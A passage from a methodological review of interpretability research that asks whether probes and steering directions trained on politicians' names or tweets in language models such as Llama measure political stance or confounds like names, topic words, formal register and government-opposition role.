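A researcher could test this explanation by first checking which names a model can identify. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) did this for the leaders of Spain's three main parties by prompting a model with 20 questions about each name, covering recognition, party and role, left-right position and views on issues. It used two invented names and a meaningless code as controls. The model clearly distinguished the leaders on several issues. For instance, its median ratings of how restrictive they were on immigration were 3, 6 and 10. If European Parliament probes worked well for members whom a model could identify in this way and failed for the rest, recognition would be the most likely explanation for the low scores.

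### Do the same attention heads matter?

The best evidence for the probes comes from a comparison of attention heads. For each condition, Nourji ranked all of a model's heads by how well their probes predicted the scores, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. Between the 116th Congress and the European Parliament, the agreement was 0.85 in Llama-2, 0.92 in Llama 3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen. Between the letter-reversal condition and the political ones, it was only 0.48 to 0.62. With shuffled labels, it stayed below 0.25.

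The letter-reversal condition used the same Americans and labels as the 116th Congress condition, yet its ranking agreed less with the Congress ranking than the European ranking did. The European probes used different people, different parties and scores from different votes, so this result is surprising if the probes merely detect American party membership. It suggests that the models handle politicians' ideology in similar places across political systems, and Nourji concludes that part of the structure is shared. He also takes the lower agreement with letter reversal as a sign that political framing contributes something beyond recognition of the name.

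Another possible explanation is the form of the prompts. The American and European prompts are worded almost identically and end in "said that", unlike the letter-reversal prompt. Some heads may carry any information about a named person to the end of a sentence of this form. They would then rank highly for both parliaments, and might rank just as highly if the label were the politician's age. Shuffled labels can't rule this out. A better control would keep the political prompt and train probes on a non-political fact about the same people. Nourji calls for tests with the names of non-politicians and for analyses that hold party or country constant.

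The probes for Congress and the European Parliament could also use different directions within the same heads, because a head's output contains many numbers and each probe could weight them quite differently. Nourji trained the two probes separately and did not report applying either one to the other legislature's politicians.

### Tests without names

Kim and colleagues also applied their probes to essays that models wrote on policy issues, and used the probes' weights to steer what models wrote. Neither use requires a politician's name in the prompt. But the essay readings were illustrations that weren't scored systematically, and steering doesn't test what the probe detects.

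*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a later master's thesis supervised by Schein, trained a probe on the usual name prompts and applied it to images using Qwen3-VL, which processes both images and text. The model received an image and a request to describe it in one sentence. The request did not name a politician. For 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the average probe score correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58.

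The portraits remove the written name, but Zhang accepts that the model may still recognise some of the faces. The difference between the parties' portraits was greatest near eye level. The Twitter images are a harder test because they include crowds, rallies, graphics and memes. They also contain other clues to party, such as the style of a rally or words on a poster. Both correlations pool the two parties, so a probe that detected only party could have produced them.

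Zhang argues that such broad transfer strengthens the case for the probe. If a direction learned from names also works on images and affects how a model judges political statements, the model has probably fused identity, party and ideology into one dimension. The results may well support that conclusion, but fusion makes stance harder to measure, because it is unclear from a score on the fused dimension which component produced it. Zhang acknowledges that the design can't fully separate ideology from cues about politicians, and proposes training on party manifestos instead.

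O'Hagan and Schein's work with GPT-3.5 includes a test that would suit a probe better. After scoring senators by name, they had the model score samples of the senators' tweets and compared the results. In the version that worked best, the model first classified each tweet as ideological or not and explained its reasoning before giving a score, and the overall correlation was 0.94. Without the reasoning step, the tweet scores matched the name-based scores among Democrats but not among Republicans. A researcher could run a name-trained probe on the same kind of tweets, remove any that reveal the author, and report the correlation separately for each party.

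## What does a probe trained on partisan tweets respond to?

A probe trained on lawmakers' names uses nothing the lawmakers wrote. Tam trained on their tweets instead, reasoning that a language model produces talk and that a score based on votes contains no information about how partisans talk. Tweets contain stances, so this probe could in principle detect them, but tweets also contain everything else that differs between the parties' accounts, including hashtags, home states and the names of opponents.

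### The scores

The 190,491 tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. Tam trained a separate probe on the last-token activations from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The cross-validated AUC rose from 0.67 at layer 5 to 0.89 at layer 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and ended near 0.945. Tam chose layer 18, where the AUC was 0.935, for the rest of the analysis. Tam also reports 0.945 for that layer, but this figure seems to include tweets the probe was trained on, and Tam treats 0.935 as the more conservative estimate.

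When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its answers show. Accuracy and AUC are on different scales, but if the probe's scores are roughly bell-shaped and the parties equally common, its AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%, some 20 points above the model's. However, the probe was trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets from the same collection, while the model seems to have answered without any labelled examples. Part of the gap may therefore come from the probe learning regularities peculiar to these tweets, rather than from partisan knowledge that the model has but doesn't use in its answers.

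Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gives a cruder direction, which did much worse than the trained probe, with an AUC of only 0.715 at layer 18. Tam infers that the partisan representation has several dimensions, but the trained probe is also a single direction, so the gap could have a different explanation. Suppose one number in the activation equals party (1 or −1) plus some noise, and a second number equals the same noise alone. The second number has the same average in both parties, so the difference of averages gives it no weight and the noise stays in the score. A trained probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover party exactly. Some of a probe's weights may therefore serve only to cancel out something unrelated to party, such as a tweet's length.

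### What the tweets contain

The collection is *PoliticalTweets*, a dataset from the user Jacobvs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its documentation is a single line giving the licence and doesn't explain how the tweets were collected or cleaned. The party labels simplify at least one case by marking Angus King, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, as a Democrat.

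The names in a tweet can help predict its author's party. Rows 1,200 to 1,276 of the data on Hugging Face contain 77 tweets that senators posted in 2021, 39 by Republicans and 38 by Democrats. Of the Republican tweets, 17 name Joe Biden, Donald Trump or one of the two parties, compared with only 5 of the Democratic tweets. A rule that labels every tweet with such a name Republican and every other tweet Democratic would get 50 of the 77 right, or 65%, while ignoring what the tweet says about the person or party. This sample is too small to give a precise figure for the whole collection, and it covers only one year, but the rule does about as well here as the model did when Tam asked it directly.

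Topic words appear less often in these rows but separate the parties more sharply. All seven tweets that contain the word "border", counting hashtags, are by Republicans, and all three that contain "climate" are by Democrats. In one of the seven, Steve Daines of Montana asks Biden to reopen the border with Canada. A probe that learned to associate "border" and "Biden" with Republicans would label this tweet correctly, even though Daines wants a border opened.

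Some clues to a senator's party have nothing to do with national politics. The two senators from Indiana, both Republicans, call their constituents "Hoosiers", and the two from Georgia, both Democrats, often mention their state. If a language model associates a state with its senators, the probe could detect their party from such words. This would not work for Montana or West Virginia, which each had one senator from each party. Individual habits are also easy to spot. In the rows on Hugging Face, the Republican Chuck Grassley writes "wk" for week and "ppl" for people, and tags his tweets "#99countymeetings".

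At the other extreme, some tweets contain almost nothing that could indicate a stance. One by John Cornyn consists of the words "Ice cream?" and a link, and one by Robert Menendez is only a link. Most of the senators' tweets end in a shortened link of random characters. Tam does not mention removing these links, so the last token of a typical tweet may have been a fragment of a web address. That would help explain why probes on the earliest layers scored low.

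### The missing checks

Tam used five-fold cross-validation. Tam does not report keeping any author's tweets or any time period entirely out of training, masking names, or running a word-count baseline. The 0.935 score therefore does not show how well the probe would do on a new politician, or how much of the score depends on names and vocabulary.

Splitting by author matters because the same people recur so often. Hugging Face lists David Valadao, a Republican congressman from California, as the author of rows 190,089 and 190,209. If all the rows in between are his, he has at least 121 tweets, and each round of a random five-way split would put about 97 of them in training and 24 in the test set. A probe could then classify his test tweets correctly by recognising his habits or his district. This risk might be smaller if the five parts followed the order of the file, because House members'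 tweets are grouped by author, so most of each member's tweets would fall into one part. Tam does not say which kind of split it was.

A split by date would test whether the probe still works after the presidency changes party. Biden replaced Trump in January 2021, and the party that had been attacking the president began defending the new one. All the senators' tweets quoted here come from 2021. If most of the collection does too, "Biden" will be a better clue to party than it would be over the full period from 2016.

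Tam reports that the probe's direction hardly changed from one training set to another. From layer 14 on, the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 when they are identical, was around 0.90 or higher. The direction therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual tweets. But each training set leaves out only one of five parts of the data, so any two share three quarters of their tweets. A confound present throughout the collection would also produce a stable direction.

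### What the strongest features detect

A probe's weight vector doesn't show what the probe responds to, so Tam broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of only a few of them. Researchers can then find the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common.

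Tam's first dictionaries were not sparse, with more than 27,000 features active on an average tweet. The final version had 32,768 features and allowed 64 to be active at a time. A probe trained on these features at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the probe trained on the full activations, so the dictionary preserved most of what the original probe used. Tam then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the ten features with the largest weights. Five of these features had a recognisable political theme. The table shows these five and one that did not favour either party.

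| Feature | Theme of its top tweets, according to Tam | Party of the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
| 19268 | Voting rights and democracy | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 12677 | Social justice, especially abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |
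| 7612 | High-conflict rhetoric from both parties | 16 to 14 |

Tam thinks the five themed features resemble "human-recognizable political talking points" more than simple word statistics. This seems right, but a talking point combines a topic, a stance and often a name. Republican senator Rick Scott's hashtag "#Bidenflation" has all three, since its topic is inflation, it includes Biden's name, and its stance is that he is to blame. A feature that responds to tweets with this hashtag could be detecting any of the three.

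The party splits help to narrow this down for some features. Democrats also mention Biden, usually with approval, so a feature that detected only his name would probably have some Democratic tweets in its top 30. Feature 9036 has none, so it must respond to more than the name, though the name combined with favourite Republican subjects would be enough to produce this split. Republicans also tweet about abortion. Steve Daines, for example, promoted the anti-abortion March for Life, and Bill Hagerty defended the ban on federal funding for abortion. A feature that detected only the topic would therefore be unlikely to have 28 Democratic tweets in its top 30, as feature 12677 does. Feature 12677 may respond to stance, or to the Democrats' vocabulary, such as "reproductive rights".

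Topic alone is enough to explain feature 27872. With a Democrat in the White House and prices rising, Republicans had much more reason than Democrats to bring up inflation. Nearly all of the feature's top tweets could therefore be Republican even if it doesn't detect whom they blame. Feature 19268 is harder to judge. In 2021 the Democrats campaigned for federal voting-rights laws, and Republicans also tweeted about elections, but often in different terms. Jim Risch of Idaho, for instance, called one of the Democrats' bills "dangerous for democracy".

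Tam chose these features because they have large weights in a probe that predicts party, so one-sided lists of tweets were likely from the start. The features' names are also less settled than they look in a table. The first paper describes feature 19268 as covering voting rights and democracy, which is a topic. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a second paper on the same model, calls it "progressive legislative advocacy", which is closer to a stance. Neither description is clearly wrong, because the topic and the stance occur together in the feature's top 30 tweets.

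Tweets that depart from the positions usually associated with their author's party would be more informative. In the rows on Hugging Face, the Republicans Joni Ernst and Mike Crapo praise a bill to help farmers earn money from cutting emissions. Rand Paul, also a Republican, applauds Biden for ending support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, and the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse accuses a commission of "killing time for the Biden Administration". Tam does not report how the features respond to tweets like these. If feature 9036 were active on Paul's praise and inactive on Whitehouse's criticism, it would be hard to argue that the feature detects opposition to Biden.

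### Neutral prompts with Republican scores

The second paper applies the probe to text that isn't partisan. Tam wrote 84 unfinished sentences on contested issues, history, science and everyday life, including "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". The Instruct model, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, completed the political ones with balanced descriptions of the arguments. Tam scored the activation that each prompt produced at layer 18, not the text of the model's answer.

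The prompts' scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388 and averaged 0.169, where positive scores are on the Republican side. The average Republican tweet scored 0.080 and the average Democratic tweet −0.086. The average prompt therefore scored about twice as high as the average Republican tweet, and its offset from zero was about as large as the 0.166 gap between the parties' averages. A user who monitored the model with this probe would conclude that the model was strongly conservative. Tam rejects that conclusion because the model's answers were neutral, and looks for another source of the offset.

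The sparse autoencoder makes it possible to divide the score into parts. It approximates an activation h as a constant vector b plus the sum of the active features, each with a direction dᵢ and a strength zᵢ. Whatever it fails to capture is an error e. Multiplying each part by the probe's weight vector w gives

w · h = w · b + Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · e

Averaged over the 84 prompts, the constant contributes 0.114 (68%), the features 0.041 (24%) and the error 0.013 (8%).

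The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't reflect the content of any particular prompt. Tam explains it as the average position of the congressional tweets on which the autoencoder trained, but this doesn't fit the scores Tam gives for those tweets. Any mixture of tweets that average 0.080 and −0.086 must average between those two numbers, and the constant, 0.114, is above both. Unless Tam computed the two sets of scores differently, the constant is not the average position of the tweets. It is more likely the starting point to which the autoencoder adds features. For the tweets, the features would then have to contribute about −0.12 on average to bring the score near zero. The split between the constant and the features depends on how the autoencoder happened to train.

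The zero point of the probe's scale does not carry over from tweets to prompts. Tam used it to separate two sets of tweets, and that training does not ensure that a neutral question about steak or evolution will score zero. The prompt format, which Tam does not specify, may also matter. If the Instruct model received the prompts in its usual chat format, they would all end with the same few tokens, which would push all 84 activations in a similar direction and narrow the range of scores.

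The five features with political themes explain none of the offset, because they were inactive on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model. Of the 20 features with the largest weights, only one was active, and it added between 0.007 and 0.024. So the features that did most to separate Republican from Democratic tweets contributed almost nothing to the prompts' scores. The probe's AUC of 0.935 measures how well it separates tweets, which it does largely by their talking points. The prompts' scores came almost entirely from other features, so the AUC doesn't show whether those scores are meaningful.

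### A feature for formal, numbered text

On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score towards the Republicans by a total of 0.232 and about 30 push it towards the Democrats by a total of 0.191, leaving the net contribution of 0.041. Feature 32143 contributes about 0.03 and is the largest contributor on all 84 prompts except the steak prompt.

The tweets that activate feature 32143 most strongly share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points, statistics, and citations of sources. They have no common topic, and cover the January 6 attack on the Capitol, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Chinese military spending, civil rights, Hamas, and fentanyl. Republicans wrote eighteen of them and Democrats wrote two. Tam concludes that the feature detects a formal register, which the Instruct model also uses when it answers questions. The probe learned from the tweets to associate this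 register more with Republicans than with Democrats, so it raises the score of a model that is about to write a neutral list.

Formal structure is the clearest confound in either paper. It correlates with the party label in the training data, has nothing to do with stance, and changes the score when the probe is applied to a different kind of text. Most obvious precautions would not remove it, because masking every politician's name or balancing the topics would leave numbered lists intact.

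Tam attributes 79.4% of the feature contribution to feature 32143, which can make its effect seem too large because the percentage is a share of the small remainder after opposing contributions cancel. The feature accounts for about 14% of everything that pushes the score towards the Republicans, and about 19% of the whole offset of 0.169. Still, its contribution of 0.03 is roughly a fifth of the distance between the average Democratic and the average Republican tweet.

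It's also unclear why the format is associated with Republicans in these data. Tam suggests that Republicans used it more often, which may be right, but the Senate and House parts of the dataset also seem to have been cleaned differently. The senators' rows are missing many numbers and apostrophes, leaving phrases such as "On February th and th". The House members' rows keep their numbers, though many of their tweets break off with an ellipsis. If the House part has a larger share of Republicans than the Senate part, text with numbers would look Republican even if both parties wrote it equally often. Comparing the feature's party split within each part would settle the question. The difference in punctuation could also have helped the original probe, for the same reason.

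### The Heritage Foundation and the ACLU

Tam also scored the 84 prompts in the base model, which is Llama 3.1 8B before the additional training. The scores were far more spread out, and the prompts at both extremes named organisations. The highest score was 1.253, for "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which names a conservative think tank. The lowest was −0.500, for "The ACLU fights for", which names a civil liberties group associated with liberal causes. "Abortion access in America should be" scored almost as low, at −0.486.

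The first two prompts take no position and end before mentioning any policy, so the difference in their scores must come mainly from the names and what the model associates with them, and perhaps slightly from the verbs. The base model continued each prompt in the organisation's own voice, praising free enterprise in one case and defending prisoners' rights in the other. The activation may therefore encode the kind of text about to follow as well as the name. Either way, a neutral sentence about a conservative organisation could get a very conservative score, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure stance.

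Tam warns against interpreting the base model's scores as partisan without first training a separate probe for that model, although the scores and the continuations appear to correlate. The existing probe was trained on activations from the Instruct model, and the base model's activations are arranged differently. On a typical prompt, the two models shared only 18 of the 64 active features.

This caution is warranted, first because the Heritage prompt scored about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, far outside the range in which the probe was trained and tested. The features also behaved oddly. Feature 9036, for attacks on the Biden administration, was active on the Heritage prompt, which does not mention Biden. Feature 12677, for social justice, was active on the prompts about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, but also on ones about a healthy breakfast, retirement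 savings and buying a car. In the Instruct model, on which the probe was trained, both organisations' scores fell within the narrow band from −0.011 to 0.388. These prompts therefore suggest that an organisation's name can change an ideology probe's score, but a proper test would use the Instruct model and change only the name.

Tam's evidence for confounds is strongest for register, where Tam traced part of the score on neutral prompts to a particular feature. The evidence for party and organisation names is suggestive. For topic, it depends on the one-sided content of the tweets and on lists of top examples in which topic and stance occur together. None of this evidence shows how far the AUC of 0.935 would fall without these clues. The dataset already contains each author's handle and the date of every tweet, so testing on unseen politicians or a different presidency would need no new data.

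Masking would need more care because the House tweets are cut off, sometimes in the middle of a name. One tweet by Derrick Van Orden in the Hugging Face dataset blames someone for fentanyl and an "overrun" border, and ends with "This is Bid…". A program that replaced only complete names would leave "Bid" as a clue.

Tam accepts that the probe's direction is, by definition, whatever separates the two parties' tweets, which may not match other ideas of partisanship. The main argument that the direction is more than a statistical artefact is that adding it to the model's activations changed what the model wrote.

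## Does successful steering show that the probe found stance?

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations as it writes, is the best argument that ideology probes detect more than vocabulary. If a probe's direction corresponded only to a few partisan words, steering with it should change little besides the model's use of those words. If the model instead defends a policy when steered one way and attacks it when steered the other way, the direction seems to carry political content that the model uses.

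Steering answers one doubt about probes, that the model may not use the information they detect. But it doesn't show which information in the direction had the effect. In the simplified probe described earlier, where score = a·topic + b·name + c·stance, steering at strength α moves the activation by αa along the topic direction, αb along the name direction and αc along the stance direction. The position the model takes could therefore change even if c is zero. Pushing activations towards those typical of Republican speakers may lead the model to write what Republicans usually write, just as naming a Republican senator in the prompt would.

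### Steered essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues steered three models with the probes they had trained on lawmakers' names. They asked each model for a statement on each of nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech, at seven steering strengths (three liberal, three conservative, and zero). They repeated this with six different numbers of attention heads, which gave 3 × 9 × 7 × 6 = 1,134 statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly conservative" to "strongly liberal".

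Stronger conservative steering generally led to more conservative ratings. When Kim and colleagues steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated conservatism was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The correlation was positive on every issue, and highest on immigration and abortion. On gun control and climate change, the models also wrote much longer essays when steered in the liberal direction.

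The effect of steering depended on which layers were steered. In Llama-2, steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, but steering heads in the last 11 gave −0.022, although heads in both regions predicted lawmakers' scores. Too little computation may remain after the late layers for a change there to take effect. Still, a probe can predict ideology well in layers where steering along its direction has almost no effect.

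Research on other concepts also finds differences between predicting a concept and steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, when side effects were held equal, the direction that best predicted a concept was not the one that best steered it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probe weights therefore include components that help predict the label but barely affect the output. In an ideology probe, one of those components could respond to topic words. The probe might then steer well because of its other components but still give a misleading score to any text about the border.

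### What did the raters respond to?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Kim and colleagues had three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rate a random sample of essays. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the ten people's average ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect agreement) and a Spearman correlation of 0.952. The sample contained only 21 essays, all from Llama-2, so the check provides little evidence about the quality of GPT-4o's ratings for Mistral and Vicuna.

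A larger problem is that GPT-4o was asked for "the political ideology of the writer", not the position taken on the issue. A rater can infer ideology from the writer's vocabulary or the people the writer quotes. Close agreement between GPT-4o and human raters doesn't rule this out, because both may use the same clues.

Party names alone can change such ratings. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) asked four language models, including GPT-4o, whether each of 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos was positive or negative about immigration. The models judged each statement with no party named and with each of four parties named. Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In the earlier experiment they replicated, ten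 human coders had also responded to these two names, but not to those of the two centrist parties.

The example essays that Kim and colleagues published don't name American parties or politicians, so their wording is the more likely clue. The immigration essay steered in the liberal direction mentions "systemic injustices", and the conservative one rejects "socialism or globalism".

Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2 neutral facts about two events that happened after its training data ended, then asked for its opinions at different steering strengths. One event was the 2023 strike by the United Auto Workers union. The model praised the strike as a display of solidarity under liberal steering and called it "unnecessary" under conservative steering. Steering clearly changed the model's position, and the model couldn't have copied either position from articles about the strike.

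The other event was the ADVANCE Act, a law to promote nuclear energy. The published opinions support the law whether the model is steered left or right. The liberal version emphasises climate change and marginalised communities, while the conservative one emphasises national security and dependence on Russia and China. Kim and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that the model can reproduce each side's reasons for supporting a law. But the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.479, about the same as the 0.470 for the strike, so the ratings can shift clearly even when the position on the law stays the same. Positive correlations on all nine issues therefore don't show that steering changed the position on all nine.

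### Reversed positions and invented quotations

Tam used the probe trained on congressional tweets to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 150 prompts about contested issues, and identified three recurring patterns. The model sometimes reversed its position, sometimes changed register (the style and vocabulary of its argument), and sometimes invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians, experts or organisations. The table summarises four of the published examples.

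| Prompt | Pushed towards Democrats | Pushed towards Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Insure every American and be fairer | Be a "nightmare for taxpayers", according to a Republican congressman |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Benefit workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute | Cost the average family $1,200 a year, according to the Cato Institute |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Be "reckless", according to Democrat Harry Reid | Raise costs for sick people, with medical charities also opposed |
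| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A "grave threat" to democracy, according to Barack Obama | "A power grab by Trump", though a larger court would be constitutional |

Steering reverses the position in the Medicare and minimum wage answers. Even without the names, a reader could tell that one answer favours the policy and the other doesn't. On Obamacare, both answers oppose repeal, and only the sources and the wording differ. Both Supreme Court answers begin by condemning the idea of a larger court. The labels almost look swapped, because the answer steered towards the Republicans attacks Trump and then defends the legality of enlarging the court. In a later paper, Tam acknowledges that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Neither paper reports how many of the 150 prompts produced a reversed position, so readers can't tell whether the Medicare or the Obamacare result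 is typical.

The invented quotations show that the direction is connected to names. Tam could not trace the quotations to the people the model credited with them, but the model usually picked people whose politics matched the direction. Tam concludes that the direction also encodes "who says what and for which side". This is impressive evidence that the direction carries meaning, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure stance.

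Steering also changed the answers to some questions that have no obvious liberal or conservative answer. When Tam asked for the best places to move to in the United States, steering towards the Democrats produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and steering towards the Republicans produced Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Questions about which car to buy and how to power a home got similar answers whichever way the model was steered. The lists of cities express no stance on a policy, so the steering direction must also carry cultural associations with the two parties.

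Some of the change in the model's answers may come from disturbing the activations at all, whatever the direction. Tam also removed the probe's direction from the activations, which should have made the answers less partisan, but the model described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument. In Tam's later paper, the undisturbed model answered the same prompt with a neutral description. The two experiments may have presented the prompt differently, but the contrast suggests that disturbing the activations can weaken the model's trained tendency to give balanced answers. Tam doesn't report a control that pushes the activations equally far in random directions, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the probe.

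The later paper also shows that steering can raise the probe's score with little change in the text. Tam steered with single features from the sparse autoencoder on 12 prompts. Pushing along feature 9036, which is associated with attacks on the Biden administration, raised the score by as much as 1.46, nearly nine times the gap between the average Democratic and the average Republican tweet. At that strength, the base model called the government's diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them in a balanced way. Tam argues that the Instruct model's additional training disconnected these features from its output. If so, the features that best separate the parties' tweets may not be the ones that reversed the Instruct model's positions on Medicare and the minimum wage. A monitor based on the probe would also have reported a large shift to the right in an answer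 that had hardly changed.

### Does the direction affect other political tasks?

In a 2025 conference paper that preceded the thesis on images, Zhang tested whether directions learned from lawmakers' names affect tasks other than writing opinions. The first task was to judge whether a statement leaned liberal or conservative. Zhang used 240 statements that GPT-4o-mini had written in the voices of 40 lawmakers on six issues. Zhang tried steering five different numbers of heads and, for each number, calculated the correlation between steering strength and the average label.

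In Llama-2, the correlations ranged from −0.72 to −0.99. A negative value here means that a model steered in the liberal direction labelled more statements conservative. (The label coding that Zhang gives would imply the reverse, but the paper's description of the results supports this reading.) In Qwen 2.5, four of the five settings gave correlations from −0.67 to −0.99, and the fifth gave 0.35. In Llama 3.1, four correlations were positive, between 0.43 and 0.94, and one was −0.55. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, one per steering strength, so a value near −1 shows that the labels moved steadily but doesn't measure how far they moved. In Llama-2, they moved from mostly "conservative" at one extreme to overwhelmingly "liberal" at the other, which is a large shift.

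Zhang thinks that steering changes the model's point of view, so that a model pushed to the left classifies more of the statements as conservative. This fits Llama-2 and Qwen, but not Llama 3.1. A simple explanation for Llama 3.1 is that pushing it in the liberal direction made the word "liberal" a more likely answer. That would be an effect on vocabulary, even though the direction came from the same kind of probe.

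In the second task, the models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on behalf of a liberal or a conservative voter, across 40 versions of the question. For the liberal voter, all three models chose Biden almost every time, whatever the steering. For the conservative voter, conservative steering made Llama 3.1 more likely to choose Trump, made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden, and had little effect on Qwen. These results count against the idea that the direction merely promotes the names of one party's politicians, since the models only had to produce a name. But the voter's ideology, which is stated in the question, nearly determines the answer, so steering has little room to change it.

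In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally, and GPT-5 judged the results. Liberal steering shifted the rewrites left, and conservative steering shifted them right. In the published example, the original statement is a call for both privacy and a supportive school for transgender students. The liberal rewrite keeps the concern for privacy and adds a reference to "systemic oppression and discrimination", while the conservative one focuses on privacy and becomes incoherent. As with the ADVANCE Act, much of the difference is in emphasis and vocabulary. Zhang suggests that future work should steer stance, emotional tone and political identity separately.

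The three sets of experiments show that steering along these directions changes the positions, arguments, vocabulary, names and cultural associations in what models write. In Zhang's later thesis, steering an image generator along a direction learned from text also changed the style of its images and the people in them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why steering can't easily separate these features. Successful steering shows that researchers can control the output, but the direction they use may combine several concepts. If two concepts always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can tell them apart. Stance, party and favourite names don't always change together in political text, but they do so often enough to make this a serious problem.

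### Rating positions with the names removed

To test whether steering changes stance, researchers would need ratings of position alone. They would collect answers to the same prompts under liberal steering, conservative steering, no steering, and steering along random directions of equal size. They would then mask the names of every politician, party, organisation and outlet, and shuffle the answers so that raters couldn't tell which condition produced them. Raters would decide whether each answer supports the policy, opposes it or takes no clear position. The Austrian experiment used a similar procedure. Researchers removed all party labels from the statements before adding new ones, and asked coders about the statement's position, not its author's ideology.

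The main result would be the share of prompts on which steering changed the position as expected, compared with the share for random directions. Among the examples above, those about the strike, Medicare and the minimum wage would count as changes, while those about the ADVANCE Act and Obamacare would not. Researchers could report changes in names, vocabulary and length separately.

Even a high share of reversals could arise because steering makes the model write as a member of one party and so take that party's usual positions. Prompts could reduce this possibility by fixing the speaker's party, as Zhang's voting questions fixed the voter's ideology. For instance, a prompt could ask for a Democrat's statement on gun control without specifying the Democrat's views. If conservative steering changed the statement to oppose background checks, but it still read as a Democrat's, the direction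 would be more likely to represent stance as well as party.

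## Does performance survive a change of topic, party role or outlet?

A random test set has the same confounds as the training set, so it can't show whether a probe relies on them. A shifted test can, because it uses texts in which the label still matches ideology but no longer matches the suspected confound. If the parties in the invented set of climate and border texts swapped topics in the test texts, the topic-only probe's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, while a probe that detected stance would score as well as before.

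In real data, vocabulary, text length and sometimes the meaning of the label change along with the topics from one year or publication to another, and any of these changes can lower the score. A stable score isn't conclusive either, because some confounds are present in both settings. For example, a senator's home state is as good a clue to party in a press release as in a speech.

Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers, not probes. It bears on probes because researchers train both on the same kinds of text with the same labels, and a clue visible in the words of a speech will usually be recoverable from a language model's activations too. Performance may drop less for probes, because a language model can relate a new bill to older ones and so may handle unfamiliar vocabulary better than word counts do. But a richer representation can also make the drop larger. Baly and colleagues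 cite a study of propaganda detection in which errors rose on articles from unseen sources, and rose more for the more powerful models.

### When government and opposition change places

*Text to ideology or text to party status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2014) uses a change of government in Canada as a natural experiment. In the 36th Parliament (speeches from 1997 to 2000), the Liberals governed and the conservative parties were in opposition. In the 39th, from 2006 to 2008, a Conservative government faced a Liberal opposition. Any lasting ideological difference between the two sides should appear in both parliaments, whereas habits of speech that come with governing should pass from the Liberals to the Conservatives.

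They combined each member's speeches into one document and used the words to train a support-vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between two groups. Within one parliament, no member appeared in both the training and the test set. The table gives the percentage of members whose side the classifier identified correctly from the English text.

| Training parliament | Test parliament | Question period | Debates | Always choosing the larger side |
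|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36th | 36th | 96.9 | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| 39th | 39th | 88.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 |
| 36th | 39th | 43.3 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| 39th | 36th | 34.5 | 36.2 | 65.5 |

The classifier did very well within a single parliament, especially in question period, when the opposition challenges ministers. Across parliaments, it did worse than a rule that assigns every member to the larger side, even though some members sat in both parliaments, which should have helped it.

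Hirst and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned who was in government, but the accuracies alone don't establish that. If a classifier found nothing it could use in the new parliament and assigned everyone to the side that was larger in its training data, it would score 44.2% on the 39th Parliament and 34.5% on the 36th, almost exactly the observed figures. A classifier that had learned only party role, and applied it confidently, should have scored far lower.

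The words the classifier relied on are better evidence. In question periods, "we", "member", "bloc" and "québécois" were among the ten strongest signs of a Liberal in the 36th Parliament and of a Conservative in the 39th. Ministers say "we" when they speak for the government, and they address a questioner as "the hon. member". "Prime", as in "Prime Minister", was the strongest sign of a conservative in the 36th and the second strongest sign of a Liberal in the 39th.

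In question period, positive emotion words marked the governing party in both the 36th and 39th Parliaments, so the link between tone and party also reversed when the government changed. A classifier using only the proportions of positive and negative emotion words reached 80.5% accuracy in the 36th and 73.1% in the 39th, compared with 60.5% and 56.8% for always choosing the larger side.

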